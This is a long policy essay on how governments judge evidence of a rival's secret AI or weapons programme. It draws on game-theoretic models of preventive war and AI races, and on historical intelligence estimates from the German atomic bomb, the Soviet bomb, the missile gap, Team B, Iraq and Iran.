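| Chance of detection (d) | Harm of war (H) | Threshold | Rival invests | War | Share of wars against a rival with no programme |
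|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 0.60 | 75% | 88% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 30 | 0.60 | 88% | 85% | 7% |
| 0.95 | 30 | 0.60 | Never | Never | None |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.20 | 33% | 83% | 64% |

War is so common here because a secret programme costs little compared with what the rival could gain from it. The differences between the rows matter more than the rates themselves. When war becomes less harmful, the threshold falls from 0.60 to 0.20 and the rival invests less often, so a low standard of evidence does deter the rival. But war stays almost as frequent, and nearly two thirds of the wars are now mistakes. Debs and Monteiro reach the same general conclusion, that states are more likely to wage preventive war against countries that are not arming when such a war would be more effective. They apply the argument to Iraq in 2003.

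When detection improves from d = 0.5 to d = 0.8, the rival invests more often. Finding nothing is then stronger evidence of innocence, so the rival can do this without pushing suspicion to the threshold. Once d passes 0.9, the rival no longer gains from investing in secret and stops.

### Suspicion that grows with silence

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model mistaken wars as the result of luck in a research programme, rather than of governments deciding at random whether to attack, which real cabinets don't do. In their model, a state must complete two stages to build a nuclear bomb. In each period, say a year, it completes the first stage with probability ε. After that, it completes the second with probability λ per period. The government watching it sometimes learns which stage the programme has reached and otherwise learns nothing.

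The government will attack a programme that it knows to be in the second stage only if the bargaining power it expects to lose outweighs the costs of war. If that condition holds, it tolerates the programme at first. It attacks when it learns that the second stage has begun, or when it has gone too long without news. After n periods of silence, its credence that the rival has reached the second stage is

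ε × S / (1 + ε × S), where S = α + α² + … + αⁿ and α = (1 − λ) / (1 − ε)

If ε is 0.3 and λ is 0.1, the credence is 0.28 after one silent period, 0.60 after three and 0.77 after five. A government with a fixed threshold of 0.60 would attack after three periods in which it had learned nothing. If λ is 0.5, the credence never passes 0.43, because a programme that had reached the second stage would probably have produced a bomb already.

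That last inference works because Bas and Coe assume that everyone learns at once when a state gets the bomb, as they would from a test explosion. An AI programme might finish without such a signal, so the government would have to count the possibility that the rival had already succeeded. Its credence that the programme had left the first stage would then rise with every silent period, to 1 − 0.7ⁿ after n periods and 0.97 after ten.

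The formula also assumes that the rival is trying. This holds in the model because the government punishes progress, not the decision to begin, so the rival always invests. A government that initially gave only a 0.8 probability to the rival trying would reach 0.47 after three silent periods instead of 0.60. With AI, where the rival's aims are disputed, that correction could determine whether the government attacks.

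The same two states, with the same interests and threshold, can end up by chance with a surprise bomb, a justified attack, a mistaken war or a crisis that passes when reassuring news arrives. A government that avoided war in one such crisis therefore cannot conclude that its standard of evidence was good.

Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* summarises how Bas and Coe tested the model on 219 peacetime cases. When estimates put a bomb less than four years away, the chance of a preventive attack was about 6 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent when the bomb seemed further off. Governments were also more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider an attack. These results fit the model, but 219 cases at these rates can include only a dozen or so attacks. Even when governments thought a bomb was near, they did not attack in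 the great majority of cases.

A state may also advance a weapons programme to get a better deal for stopping it, rather than to get the weapon. In later work on nuclear deals, Bas and Coe find that other states can negotiate an end to a programme when it is rudimentary or when it seems close to success, but not in between. The late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse the early deal and carry on. Evidence that a rival is near a decisive capability would then be weaker evidence that the rival intends to use it.

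### Deliberate ambiguity

When Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, someone suggested removing all doubt about it. He refused, because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies to attack. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) uses this case to introduce a model in which leaving rivals in doubt makes sense and may benefit even them.

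A small power can try to build advanced weapons, and can admit or refuse inspectors who never make mistakes. It does not know whether the big power it faces is a dove, which never wants to attack; a hawk, which always does; or an opportunist, which would attack an unarmed country but not an armed one. The big power fears that the small power's leader may be "crazy" and might share weapons with terrorists, which inspectors cannot check.

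If inspectors always reveal the truth, the small power tries to arm, since an opportunist will attack if they find nothing. If it always refuses inspections, doubt protects it from some opportunists and it has less need of real weapons. An ordinary leader then arms only some of the time, provided that

k / (j × g) > the chance of attack if the big power assumed that the small power had tried to arm

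Here k is the cost of the programme, j its chance of success and g the amount by which the weapons would reduce the harm of being attacked. Ambiguity makes every type of big power better off when this cost ratio falls in a middle range. If weapons are very cheap, the small power will arm anyway and secrecy only hides the fact. If they are very expensive, it would stay unarmed even with inspectors present. The drawback of ambiguity is that some opportunists attack a country that turns out to be armed.

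In this model, whether secrecy is evidence of guilt depends on the equilibrium. In one, armed and unarmed countries both refuse inspections, so a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence either way. In another that Baliga and Sjöström describe, only armed countries admit inspectors, to deter attack, so a refusal proves that a country is unarmed. Both equilibria can exist with the same costs and preferences, so a government needs to know more than its rival's interests to interpret a closed laboratory.

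In a version of the model where the big power speaks first, pressing for openness with a tough message brings inspections but also makes the small power more likely to arm, because it expects to be exposed.

Ambiguity protects the small power only because the big power would, on average, rather live with an armed opponent than fight one. Decisive AI would probably reverse that preference. A government that expected to lose its independence if it left the rival alone would be more willing to attack a rival that might have the capability, so bluffing about a secret breakthrough would be dangerous. If AI merely strengthened a country's defences, ambiguity could still protect that country.

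### Races in which nobody attacks

A state that fears its rival's progress can also speed up its own. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. They were surprised to find that the risk of an AI disaster increases when the teams know one another's capabilities.

In the two-team case, each team has a skill level between 0 and 1 and chooses a level of precaution s, also between 0 and 1. The team with the higher value of skill minus s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe win by the other team at 1 − h, where h measures hostility.

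Suppose both teams know that one leads by D. If the leader sets its precautions at s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own to just below s − D, and its expected gain is then roughly s − D. If it stays behind, it expects s × (1 − h). The follower will stay behind as long as s is no greater than D / h, so the leader sets s at D / h, which is almost zero in a very close race.

With full hostility (h = 1) and skills drawn at random, the average lead is 1/3, so if the teams know both sides' skills, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent. If they know neither side's skill, each team's best choice is s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Knowledge makes the winner more careful only when the lead exceeds 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time. A government that spies on its rival to find out whether there is an emergency could therefore make an accident more likely,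 even if neither side considers an attack.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager qualify this result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). In their model, a small lead raises a team's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. They find that information can raise or lower risk, because teams that discover they are close compete harder, while teams that discover a wide gap can relax. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads count for more.

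*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing between racing to superintelligence and pausing. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. The paper calculates how harmful that catastrophe must be, relative to the benefit of a safe win, before pausing is in each state's own interest.

For two equally advanced states in a winner-takes-all contest, their formulas imply that neither would break a mutual pause if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. This assumes that small advantages largely settle the race (σ = 0.1 in their notation). If luck matters more (σ = 0.2), the threshold falls to 0.76 times. Trust still matters, because if each state expects the other to race, neither would stop until catastrophe is 8.9 times as bad in the first case, or 2.2 times in the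 second.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, σ measures how far luck affects who wins the race. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that such uncertainty leaves more room for a pause. But the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1 in their formulas, so one of them always builds it. Adding a fixed chance that nobody could build superintelligence would shrink the gains and losses from racing in the same proportion, leaving the thresholds unchanged. The result is still useful to a government that does not know whether a sprint would put it ahead, but is of little use to one that doubts superintelligence is possible.

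*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which RAND published in June, offers a bleaker model. In the simplest version, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by sabotaging its rival whatever the rival does. An evidence threshold would not affect such a state's decision, because nothing it could learn about its rival's choice would change its own. Root finds that "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make the rivalry worse. Repeated play also makes it worse, which is unusual because players who meet again can normally punish betrayal. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes growing dangers such as misuse and misalignment.

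### Why the models disagree about intelligence

The models differ on whether a government should want to see more of a rival's programme, largely because they let it respond in different ways. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the government can punish the decision to start a programme, so near-perfect detection deters the rival from starting. In Bas and Coe's, the rival starts regardless, and the government reacts only to the programme's progress. Bas and Coe therefore warn that better monitoring may encourage proliferation, because a government that learns a programme is stuck may relax, and the programme may succeed before the next report. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot punish anyone, so news of a close race can only make them hurry.

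Real governments can both attack a rival and hurry their own AI work. News that the rival is close to decisive AI would make both more tempting, while news that it is far behind would make both less so. Whether more intelligence about rivals makes the world safer therefore depends on which news is more likely and on whether a rival could hide its decision to begin.

Most of these models also assume that states know how large the coming shift in power will be. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead has states estimate the shift from past and present capabilities. War can still happen in its model, but less often than in models that treat the shift as known. A government that feels sure a rival's AI would be decisive will therefore find more reasons for war than one that admits it is guessing. But past capabilities may be a poor guide if the feared breakthrough would be sudden.

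### The unilateralist's curse

A standard of evidence must be open to every state, as Luban argued, and several may apply it at once. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes the danger. In its model, several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each will take it if their own imperfect estimate suggests it would do good. The step happens if even one of them favours it, and the most favourable estimate is the one most likely to be too high. In one of the paper's examples, scientists accidentally create a dangerous virus. Most think it too risky to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

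A standard of evidence that looks strict to each state can be too lax when several states apply it. If five states watch a harmless AI programme, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm that leads it to act, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. With ten states it is 40 per cent. To bring the risk for five states down to 5 per cent, each would have to cut its false alarm rate to about 1 per cent.

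Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position lean towards what the group would decide, for instance by voting or by demanding stronger evidence than they would need alone. This could stop a lone state from acting when it is right, but the loss need not be large. If the five states act only when at least two of them raise the alarm, the chance of a wrongful act falls from 23 per cent to 2.3 per cent. If the threat is real and each state has an 80 per cent chance of recognising it, at least two will do so 99.3 per cent of the time.

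Those figures hold only if the states make their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same faulty report, they will be wrong together, and requiring a second alarm will not protect anyone.

### From equilibria to real decisions

A model can reveal a gap in an argument. For example, anyone who claims that more intelligence about a rival must make war less likely, or that only a guilty state would refuse inspections, has to say which assumption in these models is wrong. But the models can't show how likely an attack is, because that depends on quantities nobody has measured for AI, such as the chance of detecting a secret programme or how much power would change hands.

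Players in these models also know far more about each other than governments do. The rival in Debs and Monteiro's model stops investing when detection is good enough, but only because it knows how good detection is. A real government that keeps its surveillance methods secret may catch a programme it could have deterred. Treating a state as a single player also leaves out domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues note that a party facing an election may make choices that do not serve the country's long-term interests.

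In the RAND working paper *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash judge a preventive attack unlikely in most circumstances, though they do not dismiss the risk. Their analysis does not rely on an equilibrium. Much depends on how large a shift in power leaders expect, and on whether they believe force could prevent it without unacceptable losses. The second condition may be harder to meet. Bombs can destroy a data centre, but the researchers and their methods may survive, and a rival with chips elsewhere could resume the work. A government would then need evidence that a delay of perhaps a few months would justify a war.

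## What past estimates of rivals' weapons got right and wrong

Governments have often had to judge how close a rival was to a weapon that might upset the balance of power. Sometimes captured papers, inspections or opened archives later revealed how close the rival had been. The cases below are useful for seeing how analysts go wrong. They can't show how often this happens, because most of them are famous for someone's blunder.

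| Case | What officials believed | What was true | What the government did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb, 1942–44 | Germany was six months to three years ahead | Germany gave up the attempt in June 1942 | Built its own bomb, attacked German heavy-water supplies |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1948–49 | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 the earliest possible | First test in August 1949 | Relied on its monopoly and offered few concessions on arms control |
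| Bomber gap, 1954–57 | Hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers | About 30 of the feared M-4 type in 1956 | Built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Several hundred Soviet missiles, "almost certainly" by 1960–61 | A handful | Rushed to build its own missiles |
| Team B, 1976 | A Soviet drive for superiority, with perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | About 235 Backfires | Expanded its forces from the late 1970s |
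| Iraq, 1990 | Five to ten years from a bomb | Perhaps one to three years | Went to war over Kuwait, with two nuclear sites on its first target list |
| Iraq, 2002 | Banned weapons ("high confidence"), a nuclear bomb by 2007–09 ("moderate confidence") | No nuclear programme since 1991 | Invaded |
| Iran, 2025 | American agencies: not building a bomb. Israel: secretly working towards one | Disputed | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites |

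### The German atomic bomb

In the summer of 1942, most American physicists who worked on fission thought that Germany was ahead of them. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, found that their guesses of Germany's lead ranged from six months to three years. Arthur Compton, who helped lead the American work, wrote that June that he did not see how the Americans could catch up unless the Germans had overlooked something.

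There was real evidence behind the fear of a German bomb, though most of it was indirect. German chemists had discovered fission in Berlin in 1938. Americans who visited in 1939 reported a large team there working on separating the uranium isotope that a bomb needs. Germany had since captured the only working heavy-water plant in Europe and, with Belgium, a large stock of uranium. A rumour arrived through Switzerland that the Germans already had a chain reaction. Werner Heisenberg, whom everyone expected to lead a German project, had toured the United States in 1939, turned down every job he was offered and gone home. Houghton considers the fear reasonable. But nearly all of this evidence concerned Germany's ability to build a bomb, with very little about whether its government had decided to build one.

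In fact, Germany decided against a bomb that same June. Its experts judged isotope separation too difficult in wartime, and Hitler preferred rockets. Heisenberg later guessed that Germany had spent about 5 million marks on nuclear research and 200 or 300 million on rockets. When Germany surrendered, its physicists were still trying to achieve the chain reaction that Enrico Fermi had produced in Chicago in December 1942, according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*.

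The Allies had signs that Germany was not building an atomic bomb, but they explained them away. In Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable* on Houghton's later book, Joshua Rovner describes how General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, and his staff took the lack of evidence as a sign of good German security. When German physicists published on subjects that the Americans censored, Groves's staff suspected a trick. British codebreakers read thousands of German messages and found no trace of a bomb project, but the Americans gave this finding little weight because they could not see the source themselves.

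Those judging whether Germany was building a bomb might have learned from the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that Americans had stopped publishing on fission and warned Stalin that they were probably building a bomb. A state with a secret bomb project has good reason to censor its physicists. The articles German physicists published on fission were therefore evidence, though not proof, that Germany had no such project.

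Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) presents a stronger claim by the writer Peter Watson, that what Britain knew by the summer of 1942 made the American bomb unnecessary. A source at the Norwegian plant had reported that its heavy water was going to only two addresses, in Berlin and Leipzig, which suggested experiments rather than production. But the report could not rule out a programme that was about to expand. American research was also still at the laboratory stage that summer.

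The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that Groves sent into Europe close behind the Allied armies, settled the matter. In late November 1944 they reached Strasbourg and found gossipy letters between German physicists that showed the German work had not got beyond research. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to get one in a reasonable time. The last fears ended in April 1945, when the Allies captured most of Germany's uranium.

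The American project did not slow down. Timothy McDonnell, another of the reviewers, writes that only the justification changed, from worry about Germany to worry about the Soviet Union. Roosevelt and Churchill had already agreed in September 1944, two months before Strasbourg, that they might use the bomb against the Japanese "after mature consideration". The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of the year because he no longer had a reason to be there, and he seems to have been the only scientist to leave for that reason.

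Other measures continued after the threat had passed. In December 1944 an American agent, Moe Berg, took a pistol to Heisenberg's lecture in Zurich, ready to kill him if Germany seemed close to a bomb. Berg decided it was not. In March 1945 American bombers destroyed a uranium plant at Oranienburg, near Berlin, largely to keep it out of Soviet hands.

Rovner thinks worst-case assumptions made sense in the Second World War. The United States was already committed to destroying the German army, so a false alarm would do little extra harm, while missing a Nazi bomb could have been disastrous. This is a good defence of the intelligence effort, but a weaker one of sinking the heavy-water ferry, which killed Norwegians twenty months after Germany had given up on the bomb.

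### The first Soviet bomb

American analysts made the opposite mistake with the Soviet Union. Their July 1948 estimate, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was even "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. A year later, the CIA thought a bomb was impossible before mid-1951. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Giving a range of dates was sensible, but the test came about ten months before the earliest date in the 1948 estimate.

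Some analysts were slow to notice that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. According to the National Security Archive, CIA analysts repeated their forecast that the first Soviet bomb would probably come in 1953 just three days before President Truman announced the test. By then the explosion was three weeks old, and American aircraft had collected radioactive dust from it. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), a post-mortem in the CIA's own journal, describes the office responsible as isolated from nearly everyone else who worked on defence and foreign policy. The government abolished the office in 1950.

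The 1948 estimate stated that nobody could determine how far the Soviet project had got. It was based partly on what was known about uranium supplies and partly on a report that slow progress in 1947 had seriously disturbed Soviet leaders. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains that the CIA also followed Soviet heavy-water production without knowing that the Soviet Union had chosen a reactor that used graphite instead. Some officials' predictions were even less accurate. Houghton writes in War on the Rocks that Groves expected the Soviet Union to need twenty years to build a bomb, because he doubted that Soviet industry could support the work, and that Truman thought it would "never" build one.

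In 1945, several scientists and diplomats forecast that a Soviet test was possible by 1949. Nancy Gallagher, another contributor to the roundtable, argues that officials who wanted to keep the American monopoly shut these forecasters out of the debate. McDonnell puts more weight on the lack of access, since nobody could send an Alsos mission into Stalin's Soviet Union. That probably explains why the United States lacked proof, but it does not explain why officials were so sure they had years to spare. With so little access, they should have given a wide range of dates.

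This error did harm without leading to an attack. In 1946 the American negotiator Bernard Baruch demanded terms for the international control of atomic energy that Moscow was bound to reject. Gallagher attributes this partly to Baruch's belief that the United States had time to find an "antidote" to nuclear weapons before anyone else could build them. When the American monopoly ended sooner than expected, the shock contributed to NSC 68, a government report that called for an enormous increase in military spending. A government that underestimates a threat may neglect easy chances to reduce it, and then overreact when it discovers its mistake.

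### Bombers, missiles and Team B

American analysts underestimated the Soviet bomb, then overestimated the aircraft and missiles that would carry it. Between 1954 and 1957 they expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range bombers. In *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on what such errors mean for AI, Belfield (2022) puts the actual number of Soviet M-4 bombers in 1956 at 30, and only 93 were ever built. Over the same years the American bomber fleet grew to more than 2,500.

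The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 turned attention to missiles. By the summer of 1958, the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles, perhaps by 1959 and "almost certainly" by 1960–61. They had some grounds for this forecast, since Soviet engineers had tested such a missile before the Americans did and Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages. If the forecast had been right, a surprise attack might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

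Satellite photographs ended the scare. Belfield, drawing on the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at RAND, says the Soviet Union had exactly four missiles in 1961, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. The declassified estimate of September 1961 put the Soviet total at 10 to 25 launchers, still a small fraction of the forecast.

Ellsberg thought the most important discovery was about Soviet aims. The Soviet Union could have built many more missiles in those three years, the only period when they might have allowed it to disarm the United States, and it chose not to. He concluded that it was probably not bent on conquest as Hitler had been. Evidence that a rival could have raced ahead and did not is unusually valuable because it bears on what the rival wants as well as what it can do.

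The United States went on building missiles anyway. In the later 1960s the Soviet Union built a large missile force of its own, and American forecasts were now too low. Critics accused the CIA of complacency, and in 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts review the same secret evidence. The best-known panel, Team B, was led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. It argued that CIA analysts had counted weapons carefully but misread Soviet intentions, and that Moscow was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

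In 1993, the arms control scholar Anne Hessing Cahn compared Team B's declassified report with later evidence. The panel expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the Soviet Union had about 235. It also looked for a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound. When it found none, it suggested that the system might already be in service, undetected. Defenders of Team B reply that its main subject was Soviet doctrine, and that Soviet planners did take the possibility of fighting a nuclear war seriously. They have a point about doctrine, but the panel handled missing evidence in a way that would have let it infer almost any weapon it feared.

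The CIA's own forecasts were also too high. In 1989 it reviewed its estimates from 1974 to 1986 and found that they had consistently overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. Asking a second team to look at the evidence can expose a shared assumption, but if its members are chosen for their known opinions, their conclusions will mostly repeat those opinions.

### Iraq before and after 1991

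Before the Gulf War of 1991, most Western estimates put Iraq five to ten years from a nuclear bomb. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had been visiting Iraq's declared facilities without finding a weapons programme. After the war they discovered a large secret one. Estimates of how soon it would have produced a bomb vary, but many fall between one and three years.

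Iraq's nuclear program had escaped notice partly because it used an old method of enriching uranium, which the United States had dropped after the Second World War and few analysts thought to look for. The US Air Force's official survey of the 1991 Gulf War found that the target list just before the bombing included two nuclear sites, while inspectors later identified more than twenty. A government can therefore be right that a threat exists without knowing which sites to strike.

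Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi reactor may have contributed to this surprise. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme before the raid and began a secret one because of it, although the secret route was slower and technically harder. If she is right, the raid caused some delay but made Iraq more intent on getting nuclear weapons and its progress harder to see.

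Iraq had fooled American analysts before, and they did not want it to happen again. In an October 2002 intelligence estimate, they stated with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. They expected, with "moderate confidence", that it would have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. Much of the nuclear case concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for enriching uranium, while experts at the Energy Department thought, correctly, that they were for ordinary rockets.

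After the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's banned weapons. In Britain, Tony Blair had told the public that the intelligence established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The evidence fell well short of that standard. The Chilcot inquiry concluded in 2016 that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt, and that Britain's intelligence chiefs should have told Blair so.

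### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's intelligence agency thought Iran could probably enrich enough uranium for a first bomb in less than a week, though turning it into a usable weapon would take much longer.

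The IAEA reported at the end of May that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. On 12 June its board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, saying it had intelligence that Iranian scientists were secretly working on the components of a bomb. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. When reporters asked President Trump about Gabbard's testimony, he answered that he did not care what she had said. American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June.

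There was little disagreement about Iran's uranium, because inspectors had measured it. Whether Iran had decided to use it for a weapon is still disputed, because Israel has not published enough of its evidence for outsiders to judge. American officials also disagreed about how long the bombing had delayed Iran's nuclear program. An early Pentagon assessment suggested months, while the CIA's director spoke of years.

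Because of the attacks on Iran, inspectors lost access to the bombed sites and could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. They still had not accounted for it when the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

### Honest mistakes and political pressure

In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010), a political scientist who had advised the CIA, looked for causes of the Iraq intelligence failure other than political pressure. He thought the analysts' main conclusion, that Saddam Hussein had banned weapons, had been reasonable. Saddam had built such weapons before, used poison gas and obstructed inspectors. He had endured years of sanctions that he could apparently have ended by cooperating. Foreign intelligence services, including some whose governments opposed the war, also believed he had banned weapons.

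Jervis argues that the analysts were much too sure. Their conclusion rested mainly on its plausibility given Saddam's history, but they wrote as though it rested on recent reports. They also read each ambiguous report in the light of what they already believed, then counted it as further support. In his view, better analysis would have reached the same conclusion with less confidence. That difference could have changed the outcome under a fixed standard of 0.75, which a credence of 0.9 would meet but a credence of 0.6 would not.

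Jervis also faults analysts for not asking what they should expect to see if they were wrong. Before the Iranian revolution of 1979, the CIA assumed that the Shah would crack down hard if his throne were in real danger. When he did not, analysts inferred that his throne was safe. The Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a review of Jervis's book, calls this a "worthless metric" because it could not warn anybody until it was too late.

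Groves and Team B made a similar mistake with silence. Suppose an analyst has a credence of 0.8 that a rival has a secret programme, and that such a programme would leave some trace in intercepted messages 70 per cent of the time. Finding no trace has a likelihood ratio of 0.3, and should reduce the credence to about 0.55. If a second, independent search of the same quality also finds nothing, the credence should fall to 0.26. An analyst who assumes that the rival can hide everything will stay at 0.8 however many searches fail. (Silence raises suspicion in Bas and Coe's model only because the watchers there already know that a programme exists.)

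Some critics doubt that the Iraq estimate was an honest mistake. One, in The New York Review of Books, argues that the Bush administration needed a frightening estimate to win a vote in Congress, and cannot see why Jervis "fails to connect the dots". Slate similarly criticises the presidential commission, which found no politicisation, arguing that the commission would have recognised political pressure only if an official had explicitly told an analyst to change his views. The blog post *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* points out that neither Bush nor his national security adviser read the whole estimate at the time, and that the public campaign for war began before the estimate was written.

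These facts weaken the claim that bad intelligence caused the war, but they do less to explain why the intelligence was bad. The analysts could have been sincerely overconfident while the president had largely made up his mind. Jervis himself does not think leaders want neutral advice. In *The Limits of Intelligence*, published in The Wilson Quarterly, he says presidents want clear answers both to sell their policies and to sleep at night.

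### How often estimates are right

A fairer test includes ordinary estimates as well as famous ones. Alex Bollfrass, who spent several years in government archives, ran such a test on Cold War estimates of other countries' nuclear programmes. He writes in Good Authority that British and American estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, while continental European ones were wrong about half the time. He also finds that since the 1960s agencies have underestimated nuclear progress ten times as often as they have overestimated it. By his count, Iraq in 2003 was a rare case of overestimation.

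The 90 per cent figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because most countries have never tried to build a nuclear weapon. If 95 of every 100 estimates concern a country with no weapons programme, an agency that always answers "no programme" will be right 95 per cent of the time and miss every real programme. The balance between false alarms and missed programmes is more informative, and it suggests that someone who knows only the famous false alarms will worry too little about missed programmes.

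*Misunderestimation* (2006) describes the American record of estimating rivals' weapons as uneven, with errors in both directions. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) examined almost 200 American judgements from 1957 to 1966 about whether other countries would seek nuclear weapons. Close to 80 per cent of those he could test were correct overall, but accuracy rose from 39 per cent in 1957 to 92 per cent by 1960. Most of the 1957 errors were false alarms about countries such as Belgium, Sweden and West Germany.

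A government with a fixed standard of proof might have acted on every prediction to which its analysts gave a probability of 75 per cent or more. According to the paper's *Online Appendix*, 16 of the 36 such predictions made in 1957 and 1958 came true (44 per cent), compared with 63 of the 75 made between 1960 and 1966 (84 per cent). The threshold and the agencies were the same in both periods, but in the earlier one the government would have been wrong more often than right. The reliability of a fixed standard therefore depends on how accurate the analysts' probabilities are.

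Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures, and tests several other explanations. New spy satellites, for instance, do little to explain it, because they mostly photographed countries other than those where forecasts had improved. The CIA also checked in 1960 how accurate its 1958 estimate had been. Analysts of a rival's AI don't yet have a similar record of past estimates to learn from.

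Miller and Bollfrass may disagree less than they seem to, because wanting a weapon is different from making progress towards one. The false alarms in Miller's data concern countries that analysts wrongly expected to want the bomb. In the famous cases too, outsiders mainly overestimated what rivals would decide to do. Germany could have tried harder, the Soviet Union could have built more missiles, and Saddam could have restarted his programme, but none of them did. By contrast, the Soviet bomb of 1949 and the Iraqi programme before 1991 were real projects that had got further than outsiders thought.

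If the same pattern held for AI, analysts would tend to overestimate the chance that a rival was trying and underestimate the chance that a rival who was trying was close to succeeding. In the illustrative chain of claims, a correction might lower the first credence from 0.8 to 0.6 and raise the second from 0.3 to 0.4, which would leave their product at 0.24. The historical record would then be no reason to change the overall estimate, but it would be a good reason to look harder for evidence of what the rival had decided.

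### Belfield's lesson for AI

Belfield draws a firmer lesson from the German bomb and the missile gap. In both cases, able and well-meaning people believed they were racing a dangerous enemy that was not in fact racing. He fears that AI researchers will one day persuade themselves of an "AGI gap" and support a crash programme costing 0.4 per cent of American GDP a year, the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. If the gap were imaginary, they would have sped up a dangerous technology for no reason. He therefore wants people to be highly confident that a rival has a crash programme before they call for one.

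He also warns about secrecy. The army and navy had doubted the missile gap, but their dissents were sidelined, and the estimate that refuted it was classified above Top Secret. Rotblat was threatened with deportation if he revealed why he left Los Alamos. People with access to secrets can also trust them too much, as Ellsberg thought he had at RAND.

Belfield concedes, in reply to a reader, that he picked two memorable cases and cannot tell from them which error is more common. He mentions the Soviet bomb as an error in the other direction, but it does not affect his advice. Another reader accused him of hindsight, since the Nazis might really have been building a bomb. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. This is a large concession, because in 1942 they did not have the kind of high confidence in a German sprint that would withstand Jervis's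 criticism. With so much at stake and a comparatively small programme, an expected value calculation could have justified starting with much less confidence.

The Manhattan Project and the American missile build-up both continued after intelligence showed that the rival's weapons had been overestimated. Papers captured at Strasbourg in 1944 indicated that Germany had no atomic bomb, and a 1961 estimate sharply reduced the count of Soviet long-range missiles. By then each programme had its own staff, budget and new reasons to continue. A government considering a crash programme should therefore not assume that it can cancel the programme if the threat proves false. The expected harm of starting includes the harm of continuing after that point, so the government should require stronger evidence before it starts.

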